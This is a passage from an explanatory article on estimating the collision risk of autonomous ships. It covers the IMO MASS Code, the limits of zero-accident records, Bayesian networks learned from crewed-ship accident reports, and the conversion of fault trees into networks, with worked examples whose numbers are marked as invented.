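# Bayesian networks for the collision risk of autonomous ships: fault trees, fuzzy expert judgement and scarce accident data

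## What is an autonomous ship, and why is its collision risk hard to estimate?

An autonomous ship, or maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can operate to some degree without a crew on board, using software, remote control or both. Before it enters regular service, a government has to judge whether it is as safe as a crewed ship. Officials can consult decades of casualty records for conventional cargo ships, but autonomous ships have almost no accident history, so researchers estimate the chance of a collision from its possible causes. Many use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that an analyst can update after new observations.

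### Degrees of autonomy and the people ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted autonomous ships into four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties in 2021, and its *Autonomous shipping* describes them. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with the help of automated processes, some of which may work unsupervised for a time. At degree two, someone controls the ship from another location, but seafarers are aboard and can take over. At degree three, someone controls the ship remotely and no seafarers are aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

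The ladder is still useful shorthand, but the IMO now uses a finer description. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", and treats each function separately. Navigation may be autonomous while people aboard look after the engines, and the arrangement may change between phases of one voyage. A heavily automated ship counts as a MASS only if the technology adds to or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. Industry opinion has also shifted from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones, according to *MASS Momentum* by Michael Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, which certifies ships against technical rules.

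Much of the human work therefore moves to land, where an operator monitors or controls the ship from a control centre. The IMO text still calls for one human master to be responsible for the ship at any given moment. The master may be ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, and each needs enough time and information to understand the situation before taking command. A second ship adds to the workload, so if a centre approved to control one ship takes on another, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. Estimates of collision risk have to allow for late handovers, overloaded operators and lost radio links, which have no close equivalent on a ship steered from its own bridge.

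A collision here means one ship striking another. Hitting a fixed object such as a pier is a contact, or in legal English an allision, and running onto the seabed is a grounding. The Code lists collisions, allisions and groundings in its chapter on navigation but defines none of them in its chapter of definitions, so analysts have to decide for themselves what counts as a collision. A study that includes harbour contacts will get a higher figure than one that leaves them out, even if the ships are identical.

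### How many ships, and how many collisions?

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) calls the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships "currently limited" without giving a count, but says a growing number are in successful trials. Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, for example, used four vessels and two control centres in the second stage of its trials, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Some operators have gone beyond trials, and Goerlandt's *Risk assessment validity in the MASS Code* mentions autonomous container ships in coastal waters and remotely controlled inland vessels.

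Collisions of autonomous ships are harder to count than the ships themselves, because there is no shared record of them yet. Such a record could also supply the operating time needed to calculate a collision rate. In May 2026 the IMO committee put a reporting template and the specifications of a data repository on the agenda for its December session. Until a shared record exists, it is hard to check a claim that autonomous ships have never collided, or any claim about their collision rate. Where the calculations below start from zero collisions, that number is an assumption that favours the ships.

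### What the MASS Code asks for

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships and is not mandatory. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as its adoption target but acknowledged that it may have to reconsider the date.

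An "experience-building phase" is meant to gather operating data in the meantime. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the session by another classification society, notes that governments can adopt the binding version before completing the phase. The rules could therefore become law before much evidence is available.

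The standard of safety throughout the Code is the level "expected of a conventional ship". The IMO text gives no figure for that level, neither a maximum collision rate nor a minimum period of operation without an accident. It calls for a risk assessment, which the company seeking approval submits to the government whose flag the ship will fly. The company may assess the whole ship or single functions, but it has to consider the conditions in which the ship will sail, such as the area, the traffic and the weather limits. It should examine single failures and foreseeable events that could impair several systems at once. It should protect against these with mostly independent layers, using more where the risk is greater, and then verify that the layers work. Simulation may form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale trials.

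The Code does not prescribe a method. A footnote lists general standards on risk assessment and on the safety of electronic systems. It also lists a tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. The company must justify the form of its results and agree it with the authorities. It could therefore submit a collision probability from a Bayesian network, and the official who received it would have to judge how reliable it was.

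Floris Goerlandt, who holds a research chair in maritime risk management at Dalhousie University in Canada, criticised the draft of September 2024 for setting almost no requirements for the quality of a risk assessment. Research suggests that different teams find different hazards in the same system and rate the risks differently. Goerlandt's concern is that everyone will believe, without good reason, that the analysts have dealt with the risks. The adopted chapter on risk assessment does little to meet this objection. Under it, personnel must have "relevant expertise", as the authorities require, but officials are given no test for telling a sound analysis from a poor one.

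### What zero collisions would prove

It might seem simpler to wait, let the ships sail and count. The trouble is the amount of sailing this takes. The usual unit of exposure is the ship-year, one ship in operation for one year. Suppose that each ship-year carries the same small probability p of a collision, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no collision in n ship-years is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians conventionally look for the value at which that record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

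(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After n ship-years without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/n for large n. To show with this confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 ship-years, a fleet needs about 3,000 ship-years without a collision (2,995 without the approximation). That would take 30 ships a century and 300 ships ten years. Four ships, the number in the Japanese trials, could after one year without a collision rule out only rates above roughly 0.53 per ship-year, or about one collision per ship every two years. Rates that high were already implausible before any trial.

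The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of how often crewed ships collide. A lower target takes proportionally longer, so 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 ship-years.

If a single collision occurs, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs some 4,700 ship-years to support the same claim. A ship that is safer than the target may well fail the test too. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000 per ship-year, half the target rate, the chance of completing 3,000 ship-years without a collision is only about 22%.

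The assumption that ship-years are identical and independent is also optimistic. Ships that run the same software share its faults, so a hundred of them sailing for a year may provide less evidence than a hundred independent ship-years. Under the MASS Code, the operator should re-evaluate the description of how the ship operates whenever its hardware or software changes, and a major update may call for a new survey. It is then debatable whether ship-years from before the update still count, and frequent updates make this problem worse.

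### A Bayesian network with two variables

The causes of collisions are easier to study than collisions themselves because they are more common. Fog is frequent and sensors miss objects, and engineers can study both without waiting for a collision. Conditions that make an accident more or less likely, including these and poor training of shore operators, are called risk influencing factors. A Bayesian network links these factors with arrows from cause to effect and assigns probabilities to each factor.

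The smallest useful network has two variables, fog and sensor failure, and one arrow from the first to the second. Sensor failure here means that the ship's sensors miss another vessel nearby. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that fog is present in 10% of encounters with other ships. This is the prior probability of fog, its probability before any evidence about the encounter comes in. Sensor failure needs a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of a variable's states for every combination of states of its direct causes. With one cause there are two rows:

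| Visibility | Sensors fail | Sensors work |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Clear | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Calculating forwards, from cause to effect, gives the overall probability of a failure. The analyst weights each row by how often its condition occurs:

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.020 + 0.018 = 0.038

The sensors fail in 3.8% of encounters. If a weather report confirms fog, the analyst sets the probability of fog to 1, and the failure rate rises to 20%.

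The same network also works backwards, from effect to cause. Suppose that the sensors have failed and a shore operator wants to know whether fog was present. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(fog | failure) = P(failure | fog) × P(fog) / P(failure) = 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.038 ≈ 0.53

This is the posterior probability, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Counting cases shows why it is so much higher than 10%. Of 1,000 encounters, 100 happen in fog and 20 of those involve a failure, while the other 900 happen in clear weather and 18 of those involve a failure. Fog was therefore present in 20 of the 38 failures. An investigator can use this result to decide where to look first, but it does not prove that fog caused any particular failure.

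The result also depends heavily on the probabilities in the table, even though the arithmetic is exact. If the chance of failure in clear weather is raised from 0.02 to 0.05, the overall probability of failure becomes 6.5% and the posterior probability of fog drops to 31%, so fog is no longer the more likely condition. Few people could say from experience whether 0.02 or 0.05 is the better estimate.

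Networks for real ships have many more variables, and their tables grow fast. An effect with ten direct causes, each either present or absent, needs a table with 1,024 rows. For autonomous ships, hardly any of those rows can be filled from records, so the rest have to be filled by judgement. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) use a network to estimate how likely and how severe a collision or grounding would be at each point of a possible route. A route planner then uses these estimates to steer a simulated vessel into a harbour. They write that the probabilities express a degree of belief given the modellers' background knowledge, not a counted frequency. That knowledge includes the layout of the network and the judgements behind its tables. The network does not express how uncertain that knowledge is, so a posterior of 0.53 looks the same whether it is based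 on a thousand trials or one engineer's guess.

Researchers who apply this approach to autonomous ship collisions usually combine it with a fault tree and fuzzy expert ratings. The fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event such as a collision down into basic events through AND and OR gates, supplies the causes and the arrows between them. To fill in the missing probabilities, experts describe a cause as, say, "unlikely", and the researchers convert the word into a range of values and then into a single number. Goerlandt argues that fault trees assume accidents follow a linear chain of causes, which suits a pump better than a ship whose safety depends on software, shore staff and several organisations reacting to one another. The ratings are also a weak point, because they come from people who have rarely or never seen an autonomous ship in trouble.

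## What can accident records from crewed ships tell us?

Some Bayesian networks of ship accidents need little expert judgement. With enough accident investigation reports, software can count how often each risk influencing factor accompanied each type of accident, such as a collision, grounding or contact, and fill in the probability tables from the counts. These reports concern crewed ships, though, so an analyst has to decide how far the counts apply to autonomous ships.

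### From reports to rows of data

Accident reports are narratives, so someone has to read each one and enter its details in a spreadsheet, with one row per ship and one column per factor, before software can use them. Fan, Yang and colleagues, in *Analysis of maritime transport accidents using Bayesian Networks*, did this by hand for UK and Canadian reports from 2012 to 2017. They discarded cases such as drownings in cruise ship swimming pools, which left 161 accidents and 208 ships. Each row records which of nine accident types occurred and the states of 16 factors, including the ship's age and tonnage, what it was doing at the time (its "operation"), the weather, the traffic and the quality of the information available to the crew.

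Some columns, such as tonnage, are simple to fill in, but others depend on the investigator's view of the causes. The team coded a vessel's condition as good if the ship was sound or if its condition had nothing to do with the accident. A badly maintained ship that ran aground because the officer on watch fell asleep would therefore count as being in good condition. Nobody could fill in that column before the accident, which matters when researchers say that their models predict accidents.

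Choosing the factors also takes judgement. In *Incorporation of human factors into maritime accident analysis* (2020), a second study of the same 208 ships, Fan, Blanco-Davis and colleagues merged 77 factors from the reports into 32. They kept the 14 that appeared more often than average, in at least 19.35% of the ships, and combined them with the earlier 16. Five were on both lists, making 25 in total. Fatigue (13.5% of the ships) and poor lookout or over-reliance on instruments (15.4%) fell below the cutoff. Li, Wang and Yang likewise used 294 collision reports to choose the factors for their 2024 model of autonomous ship collisions.

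### Naive Bayes: counting with one strong assumption

A naive Bayes network draws its arrows from the accident type to each factor, even though the factors come before the accident. Each factor's conditional probability table then needs only nine rows, one per accident type. If the arrows ran the other way, the 16 factors of the first study would give the accident type a table with about 70 million rows, and there were only 208 ships to fill it. Reversing the arrows requires the assumption that the factors are independent of one another once the accident type is fixed, which is why the method is called naive.

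The tables then come from counting. The published figures imply that 43 of the 208 ships were in collisions, and that 39 of those 43 were "on passage", meaning under way between ports and not, for example, fishing or towing. That is 91%, but the table gives 78.4%. The difference matches a common rule that adds one imaginary ship to every state, so that no state gets a probability of zero merely because the sample is small. Ship operation has eight states, and so

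P(on passage | collision) = (39 + 1) / (43 + 8) = 40/51 ≈ 0.784

The imaginary ships have little effect in large samples, but they matter in this one and can outweigh the real ships for rare accident types. The sample contains only seven flooded ships, so the eight imaginary ones outnumber them in this row. The researchers warn that their flooding results are not robust.

Bayes' rule turns the table round. Collisions make up 20.3% of the cases in the network, and 40.0% of all ships in it are on passage, which gives

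P(collision | on passage) = 0.784 × 0.203 / 0.400 ≈ 0.398

The software handles further observations in the same way. For each accident type, it multiplies the overall share by the probability of each observed state, then rescales the nine products so that they add up to 1. For a ship in transit at night, on passage, in good weather and a good sea but in difficult waters or traffic, the product is about 0.0035 for collision and 0.00018 for grounding. After rescaling, collision has a probability of 85.1% and grounding 4.5%.

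### Tree-augmented naive Bayes: letting factors depend on each other

The independence assumption is plainly false for some pairs. Long ships also have high tonnage, so naive Bayes treats one fact about size as two pieces of evidence. A tree-augmented naive Bayes network repairs part of this by allowing each factor one more arrow, from one other factor. To decide which pairs to join, the software calculates how closely two factors A and B go together among accidents of the same type C:

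I(A; B | C) = Σ P(a, b, c) × log [ P(a, b | c) / ( P(a | c) × P(b | c) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of states. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero when the two factors are independent within every accident type and grows as they become more closely linked. From the 300 possible pairs of the 25 factors, the software keeps the 24 links that connect all the factors without forming a loop and have the largest total conditional mutual information. It then picks one factor as the root, points every link away from it, and adds an arrow from the accident type to each factor.

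Because the choice of root is arbitrary, an arrow from ship type to ship length, for example, does not show that one causes the other. Fan and colleagues asked domain experts to check the learned links, and the experts changed none of them. Mazaheri, Montewka and Kujala (2016), in *Towards an evidence-based probabilistic risk model for ship-grounding accidents*, modelled causes more directly. For each of 115 grounding reports, they drew a small diagram of what had led to what, then merged the diagrams into one network. Experts supplied the links and probabilities that the reports did not support, so the network still relied partly on the judgement that learning from data was meant to avoid.

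The extra arrows also make the tables larger. If ship operation depends on both ship type (ten states) and accident type (nine), its table has 90 rows of eight cells. The add-one rule adds an imaginary ship to each cell, so 720 imaginary ships are counted with the 208 real ones. This probably explains why the two UK and Canadian studies give different shares of ships on passage, although both used the same ships. By the published counts, 101 of the 208 ships (49%) were on passage, but the share is 40.0% in the naive Bayes network and 23.7% in the tree-augmented one.

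The ranking of factors also changed. Both studies rank factors by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a factor reduces uncertainty about the accident type. Naive Bayes put ship operation first, followed by voyage segment (whether the ship was departing, arriving, in mid-water and so on) and ship type, with ship age seventh. The tree-augmented network put ship age first. A shipowner who used either list to decide on spending would be relying on a ranking that changed this much when the method changed and nine factors were added.

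### How well do the learned models predict?

In their first study, Fan and colleagues checked only that the model responded sensibly. A small change in one factor had to change the result, and changing several factors together had to change it at least as much as changing only some of them. A network with badly wrong probability tables could pass both tests. The second study added a case from outside the sample, the bulk carrier *Gülnak*, which struck a moored ship on the River Tees in England in 2019. The model gave collision a probability of 78.1%, which is encouraging but only one case.

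It is better to test a Bayesian network on accidents that were not used to build it. Li, Ren and Yang (2023), in *Data-driven Bayesian network for risk analysis of global maritime accidents*, took 1,105 records from the IMO's casualty database and completed the ship details from a commercial register. After they removed fishing vessels, domestic ferries, naval ships and incomplete records, 402 accidents from 2017 to 2021 remained, each with 23 factors and one of 11 accident types. Ship type, ship operation and voyage segment were the most informative about the accident type, followed by three measures of size: deadweight, length and engine power.

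The researchers set aside 80 of the 402 records at random and trained a tree-augmented network on the rest. It predicted the right accident type in 72 of the 80 (90%), including 15 of 16 collisions and 10 of 12 groundings. Always guessing "collision", the most common type in the test set, would have scored 20%. With only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from roughly 81% to 95%. The model also assigned a probability of 91.4% to a 2022 collision on a Chinese inland waterway. The researchers call this figure a prediction accuracy, but it is the probability for a single case.

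The 90% has another limitation that a larger test set would not remove. As in the earlier studies, the coding of factors such as vessel condition depends on whether they contributed to the accident, so the network receives a description from someone who already knows the outcome. Identifying the type of a past accident from such a description is easier than warning a ship before an accident happens.

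Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of risk factors and scenarios*, studied 234 contact accidents, in which ships struck terminals, bridges, reefs or other objects, in China, the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. They learned the Bayesian network's arrows with the tree-augmented method and its tables with expectation-maximisation, which fills gaps in the data with estimates from the current tables, recalculates the tables and repeats until they barely change. They tested the model by k-fold cross-validation, which tests it on each part of the data in turn after training it on the other parts.

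Poor safety awareness, lack of technical experience and failure to recognise the hazard were frequent in these accidents, but the results were most sensitive to the area and to the ship's operation, type, speed and width. This may be because human failings occur in contacts of every kind, so they do little to distinguish a ship that hit a bridge from one that hit a terminal.

### Why accident records do not give the probability of an accident

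All these networks contain only ships that had accidents. They estimate the probability of a collision given that some accident happened, whereas a regulator wants the probability of a collision in the first place. Under any given conditions the two are related by

P(collision) = P(accident) × P(collision | accident)

Accident records supply only the last term. The 85.1% above is therefore a share of accidents under those conditions, and the chance that a ship sailing at night in difficult traffic will collide is far below 85%. To find P(accident), an analyst must also know how many voyages ended safely.

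An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a fleet makes 100,000 voyages, and that collisions and groundings are the only accidents:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Voyages | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Accidents | 90 | 60 |
| Collisions | 54 | 24 |
| Collisions as a share of accidents | 60% | 40% |
| Collisions per voyage | 0.06% | 0.24% |

A voyage in fog is four times as likely to end in a collision, but an analyst with only the accident reports would see more collisions in clear weather, and a larger share of collisions among the accidents there. If 40,000 of the voyages had instead taken place in fog and 60,000 in clear weather, with the same accidents, the collision rates would be 0.06% in fog and 0.09% in clear weather, and fog would look safer. The accident reports are identical in both cases, so no method that learns from them alone could tell the cases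 apart.

Weather came last of the 16 factors in the naive Bayes study, which means only that it did little to distinguish one accident type from another. If bad weather doubled the rate of every type, it would still come last. Li and colleagues recommend restricting high-risk coastal areas to daytime operation, after finding that bulk carriers, tankers, coastal waters and night all become more likely when the model assumes a collision. The advice may be sound, but supporting it requires a count of the ships that passed the same coast safely at night. A larger sample does not solve this problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven Bayesian network model for risk influencing factors quantification*, used 55,469 accidents from 2002 to 2022 and concluded that older, smaller ships in the North Atlantic have a higher probability of accidents. Accident records alone cannot distinguish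 a higher probability from heavier traffic or more complete reporting there.

Dividing casualty counts by even a crude measure of exposure, such as fleet size, can change which type of ship appears more dangerous. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) compiles the casualties that EU states report, and its *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) counts 13,808 cargo ships and 6,346 passenger ships involved between 2015 and 2024. But the annual figure per 1,000 EU-flagged ships is higher for passenger ships (247) than for cargo ships (147). Ferries may make many more trips than cargo ships, so a rate per voyage could change the order again. Ship traffic data can supply the voyage counts.

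Accident reports are also a selective record because authorities investigate only some accidents. EU bodies launched 1,123 investigations in the same decade, against 26,751 reported casualties and incidents, or about 4%. Mazaheri and colleagues point out that authorities often investigate only the accidents that seem likely to improve safety awareness. Their study added 90 mandatory reports by Finnish pilots on incidents that stopped short of a grounding, partly to learn what had prevented one. It excluded voluntary reports as too unreliable.

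### What carries over to autonomous ships

A model learned from crewed ships describes their crews as well as their hulls and the sea. Some factors disappear with the crew, others move ashore, and the new ones have no column in the data. The percentages below are the shares of the 208 ships for which Fan and colleagues coded the problem:

| Problem in the crewed-ship reports | Share of ships | On a ship with no crew aboard |
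|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or sleepiness | 13.5% | Gone from the bridge, possible in the control centre |
| Poor lookout or over-reliance on instruments | 15.4% | Sensors and software keep the lookout |
| Poor communication and coordination | 30.8% | Depends on a link between ship and shore |
| Insufficient or outdated information | 45.7% | Remains; a shore operator has no window to check against |
| Loss of the communication link | No category | New |
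| Remote hijacking of the controls | No category | New |

The add-one rule doesn't help with the last two rows, because it gives a small probability to a state missing from the sample only if the researchers have included a column for that state. The probabilities of factors that still apply to autonomous ships may also change. Fog limits what an officer can see from the bridge, but an autonomous ship may rely on radar, cameras or both, and the records contain no estimate of how often those sensors would miss another vessel.

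Researchers have nevertheless used these records to reason about autonomous ships. Li and colleagues cite a study by Zhao, Yuan and Yu (2021) that trained a network on 160 accident reports from the Yangtze, dated 2013 to 2019, to look for potential causes of accidents involving autonomous vessels. In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation safety*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) went through 100 accident reports and asked whether each accident would have happened with nobody aboard, and with what consequences. They expected fewer collisions and groundings, but worse outcomes from accidents such as fires, because no crew could limit the damage. Gezer and colleagues cite this study and repeat the warning about consequences.

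The method is biased towards underestimating how often accidents will happen. An analyst who starts from a list of past accidents can remove some, but cannot add those that crews prevented or those that only an autonomous ship could have. The conclusion about consequences is less affected because it concerns accidents that did occur.

De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021) used casualty statistics in *The impact of autonomous ships on safety at sea* and concluded that uncrewed ships could save lives. An uncrewed ship has no crew to lose, so fewer seafarers could die even if it collided more often, though the people on the other ship would bear the extra risk.

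### Human action in EU casualties

The case for automation often begins with human error, and a study of human factors by Fan and colleagues cites a range of 75% to 96% of maritime casualties from earlier literature. The EU figure is lower: Gezer and colleagues report, from European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) data, that 54.2% of the casualties and incidents that EU and EEA states investigated between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. EMSA also reports percentages with other denominators. It classes 57.7% of all "accident events", the individual events behind the casualties, as human actions, and finds a human influence on 78.8% of contributing factors. Its executive summary presents the 78.8% as a share of casualties, which the underlying chapter does not support.

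None of these figures measures how many accidents automation would prevent. They cover far more than collisions. Over a quarter of the reported casualties involved harm to people, in falls for example, which an uncrewed ship avoids because no one is aboard. A casualty that involves a human action may also have happened without it, from other causes. And people remain in the system as programmers, maintenance staff and shore operators. Even where the accident event was an equipment failure, EMSA assigned 55.7% of the contributing factors to human behaviour, so a ship with more equipment may create more opportunities for human error, earlier and further from the bridge.

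The largest omission from accident records is the accidents that crews prevent. Suppose that 54 of every 100 casualties involve a human action, and that automation prevents two thirds of those 54, or 36. Suppose also that crews rescued 1,000 other dangerous situations, and that automation would mishandle 3% of them. That adds 30 casualties, for a total of 94, a fall of 6% rather than the 54% that a reader might infer from the share involving human action. If automation mishandled 5%, the total would rise to 114. All these numbers except the 54 are invented, because nobody has a reliable count of the rescues. The EU database should contain some of them as "marine incidents", which endanger a ship without serious harm. EMSA would expect incidents to outnumber casualties, but they make up only 15.5% of the reports.

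## How does a fault tree become a Bayesian network, and what does that add?

Accident records describe crewed ships, so they cannot provide a complete list of the ways an autonomous ship might collide. A fault tree lets analysts draw up the list by reasoning. They put the accident at the top of the tree, as the top event, and ask what could cause it. They then ask the same question about each cause until they reach causes whose probability they can estimate. These last causes are called basic events, and any between them and the top event are intermediate events.

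Aerospace and nuclear engineers have used fault trees for decades. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from making further numerical estimates until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to such estimates after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US nuclear regulator's 1981 handbook became the leading guide to fault trees.

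### Gates and minimal cut sets

Gates show how events combine. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For independent inputs with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Take a single encounter in which two ships are heading for each other, with invented numbers. They collide only if both fail to get out of the way, so the top gate is an AND gate. The other ship fails if its lookout misses the autonomous ship (probability 0.048). The autonomous ship fails if its sensors miss the other ship (0.029) or its steering gear breaks down (0.010), which calls for an OR gate:

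Autonomous ship fails: 1 − 0.971 × 0.990 = 0.0387

Collision: 0.0387 × 0.048 = 0.0019

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient for the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One is sensor failure with lookout failure, and the other is steering failure with lookout failure. A better lookout would help against both.

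A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. In *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013, first published in 1999), Portinale and Bobbio analyse an industrial controller that processes a signal in three parallel channels and takes a majority vote. Of the 59 minimal cut sets in its fault tree, 58 are pairs of failures and one is a single event, the failure of the voter. The voter is far more reliable than the processors, but because it has no backup, it has failed in 11.8% of system failures.

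### Which causes went into the 2024 model?

In *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions using an FTA-FBN model*, Li, Wang and Yang (2024) built a fault tree for ships at the third degree of autonomy, which are remotely controlled with nobody aboard. They began with 330 accident reports from China's Maritime Safety Administration, dated 2015 to 2021, and kept 294 after removing inland collisions and irrelevant cases. They then selected the factors that occurred more than 15 times, or in roughly 5% of the reports. They chose this cutoff by professional judgement, to avoid giving rare factors too much attention. Fan and colleagues used a cutoff nearly four times as high.

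The team then compared the factors with the literature on autonomous ships and asked specialists to review them. The final tree has 27 basic events:

| Group | Basic events | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Shore operators: improper operation, late avoiding action, failure to give way, poor training, poor coordination with the ship. Developers: poor system design, coding errors | 7 |
| Ship and equipment | Missed maintenance, incomplete safety management, failure of radar, other sensors or the link to shore, overloading, poor ship design, weak target recognition, weak judgement of the situation, weak understanding of the surroundings | 10 |
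| Attacks | Hacking, remote hijacking, false information, piracy or terrorism | 4 |
| Environment | Low visibility, bad weather, swell and currents, heavy traffic, failed navigation aids, obstacles | 6 |

The paper lists 13 of the 27 factors as applying to both crewed and autonomous ships and 14 as applying only to autonomous ones. The accident reports could therefore have supplied at most 13, and the rest must come from the literature and the specialists. The division is debatable, because failure to give way is on the autonomous-only list although officers on crewed ships also break that rule. The researchers dropped eight crew-related factors, including poor lookout and seasickness.

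A trial supports at least one of the new causes. An engineer told the team that coding errors had kept an autonomous ship from avoiding another vessel during a test, nearly causing an accident.

Every gate in the tree is an OR gate. Poor training, missed maintenance and radar failure each appear under two intermediate events. Missed maintenance, for instance, counts as both a management problem and a cause of equipment failure.

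### Converting the tree

Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, showed with two colleagues that analysts can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network. The conversion, which their earlier conference paper also sets out, has five steps:

1. Draw a node for each basic event. If an event appears in several places in the tree, draw only one node for it.
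2. Draw a node for each gate together with the event it produces.
3. Connect the nodes as in the tree, with arrows running from causes towards the top event.
4. Give each basic event its probability from the tree as its prior probability.
5. Fill in the conditional probability table of each gate with zeros and ones.

With two causes, the tables in step five give the output event these probabilities:

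| Cause 1 | Cause 2 | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs | Occurs | 1 | 1 |
| Occurs | Absent | 0 | 1 |
| Absent | Occurs | 0 | 1 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0 |

The rule about repeated events prevents a serious error. Suppose two systems share a radar that fails with probability 0.01, and an accident happens only if both systems fail. With two separate radar nodes, the probability that both systems lose their radar would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With one node, it is 0.01, which is correct. For the same reason, the 2024 model has a single node for poor training, with two arrows leading out of it.

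The conversion alone does not change the probability of the top event. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2011), in *Safety analysis in process facilities*, compared the two methods on a system that feeds propane into a processing column through an automatic valve, with a manual valve as backup. Both gave a failure probability of 0.2720. A network's advantages come from information the analyst adds and from calculating the probabilities of causes once a failure is observed.

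### Fog as a shared cause

The probabilities of 0.029 and 0.048 in the encounter example are averages over all weather, and both failures are much more common in fog. Suppose that fog is present in 10% of encounters:

| | In fog | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensors fail | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| Other ship's lookout fails | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| Both fail | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 0.0062 |

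An analyst who treats the two failures as independent multiplies the averages and gets 0.029 × 0.048 = 0.0014. A network with an arrow from fog to each failure multiplies within each kind of weather first:

0.1 × 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0060 + 0.00018 = 0.0062

Under these assumptions, the true figure is more than four times the first one, because the same fog can make both seemingly independent safeguards fail. The network also gives the posterior probability of fog when both have failed, which is 0.0060/0.00618, or 97%.

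A fault tree can produce the same 0.0062 if the analyst splits it by hand into a foggy branch and a clear one. That is easy with one shared cause, but ten shared causes would need 1,024 branches.

The modeller has to add the arrows from fog separately, because converting the fault tree does not create them. The 2024 model does not include them. It puts low visibility and bad weather in the environment group, and sensor failure and loss of the link to shore in the equipment group, and the two groups connect only at the top of the network. The paper lists bad weather as a cause of communication failure, but the network has no arrow between the two, so its basic events are as independent as they were in the tree.

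### Diagnosis, softened gates and extra states

Fault tree software can rank cut sets by probability, but a network can also update the probability that each component has failed once the system fails. In the controller, the digital input units are slightly more likely to fail than the output units over 400,000 hours of operation (10.6% against 9.3%). If the whole system has failed, however, an output unit is more likely to have failed than an input unit (20.4% against 17.2%), because the inputs have more backup, so an engineer should check the outputs first. In the propane system, the probability that the operator failed to close the manual valve rises from 27% to 73% once the system has failed.

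The network's probability tables can also contain values between zero and one. Portinale and Bobbio suppose that their controller can borrow a spare power supply, which is free 30% of the time when both regular supplies are down. The loss of both regular supplies then stops the system with probability 0.7 instead of 1. They also add a small "leak" probability of 0.0001 for causes that nobody has listed, so that the system can fail even when every modelled part works.

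Replacing a fault tree's strict gates with probabilistic ones can affect the result more than any other modelling choice. The 2024 model uses noisy-OR, a rule that builds a conditional probability table from one number per cause, and gives a collision probability of 1.9%. With strict OR gates, the same 27 basic-event probabilities would give about 10.5%.

A node may also have more than two states. Khakzad and colleagues added an alarm to the propane system and gave its node three states: it sounds correctly, sounds for no reason or stays silent. The operator's chance of closing the manual valve depends on which of these occurs. Adding the alarm reduced the probability of system failure from 27% to about 12%. Similarly, a shore operator may rely on alarms to notice a ship in trouble, and a tree that treats the operator's failure as independent of the alarm's would miss this dependence.

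### Mistakes that carry over

If the analyst leaves a cause out of the fault tree, it will also be missing from the network. In the fog example, suppose that low sun impairs the autonomous ship's cameras and the other ship's lookout as much as fog does, and that it occurs in 5% of encounters, never together with fog. The probability that both fail is then 0.0092 instead of 0.0062, and the posterior probability of fog, given that both fail, is 65% instead of 97%. An investigator using the incomplete network would be nearly certain that fog had been present, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

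A leak probability can raise the total to allow for unknown causes, but someone has to guess its size, and it doesn't identify those causes. A wrong gate is no easier to detect in the network than in the fault tree, because the network copies it into a table of zeros and ones. Replacing those with less extreme probabilities keeps the same basic pattern.

### Can heavy traffic cause a collision by itself?

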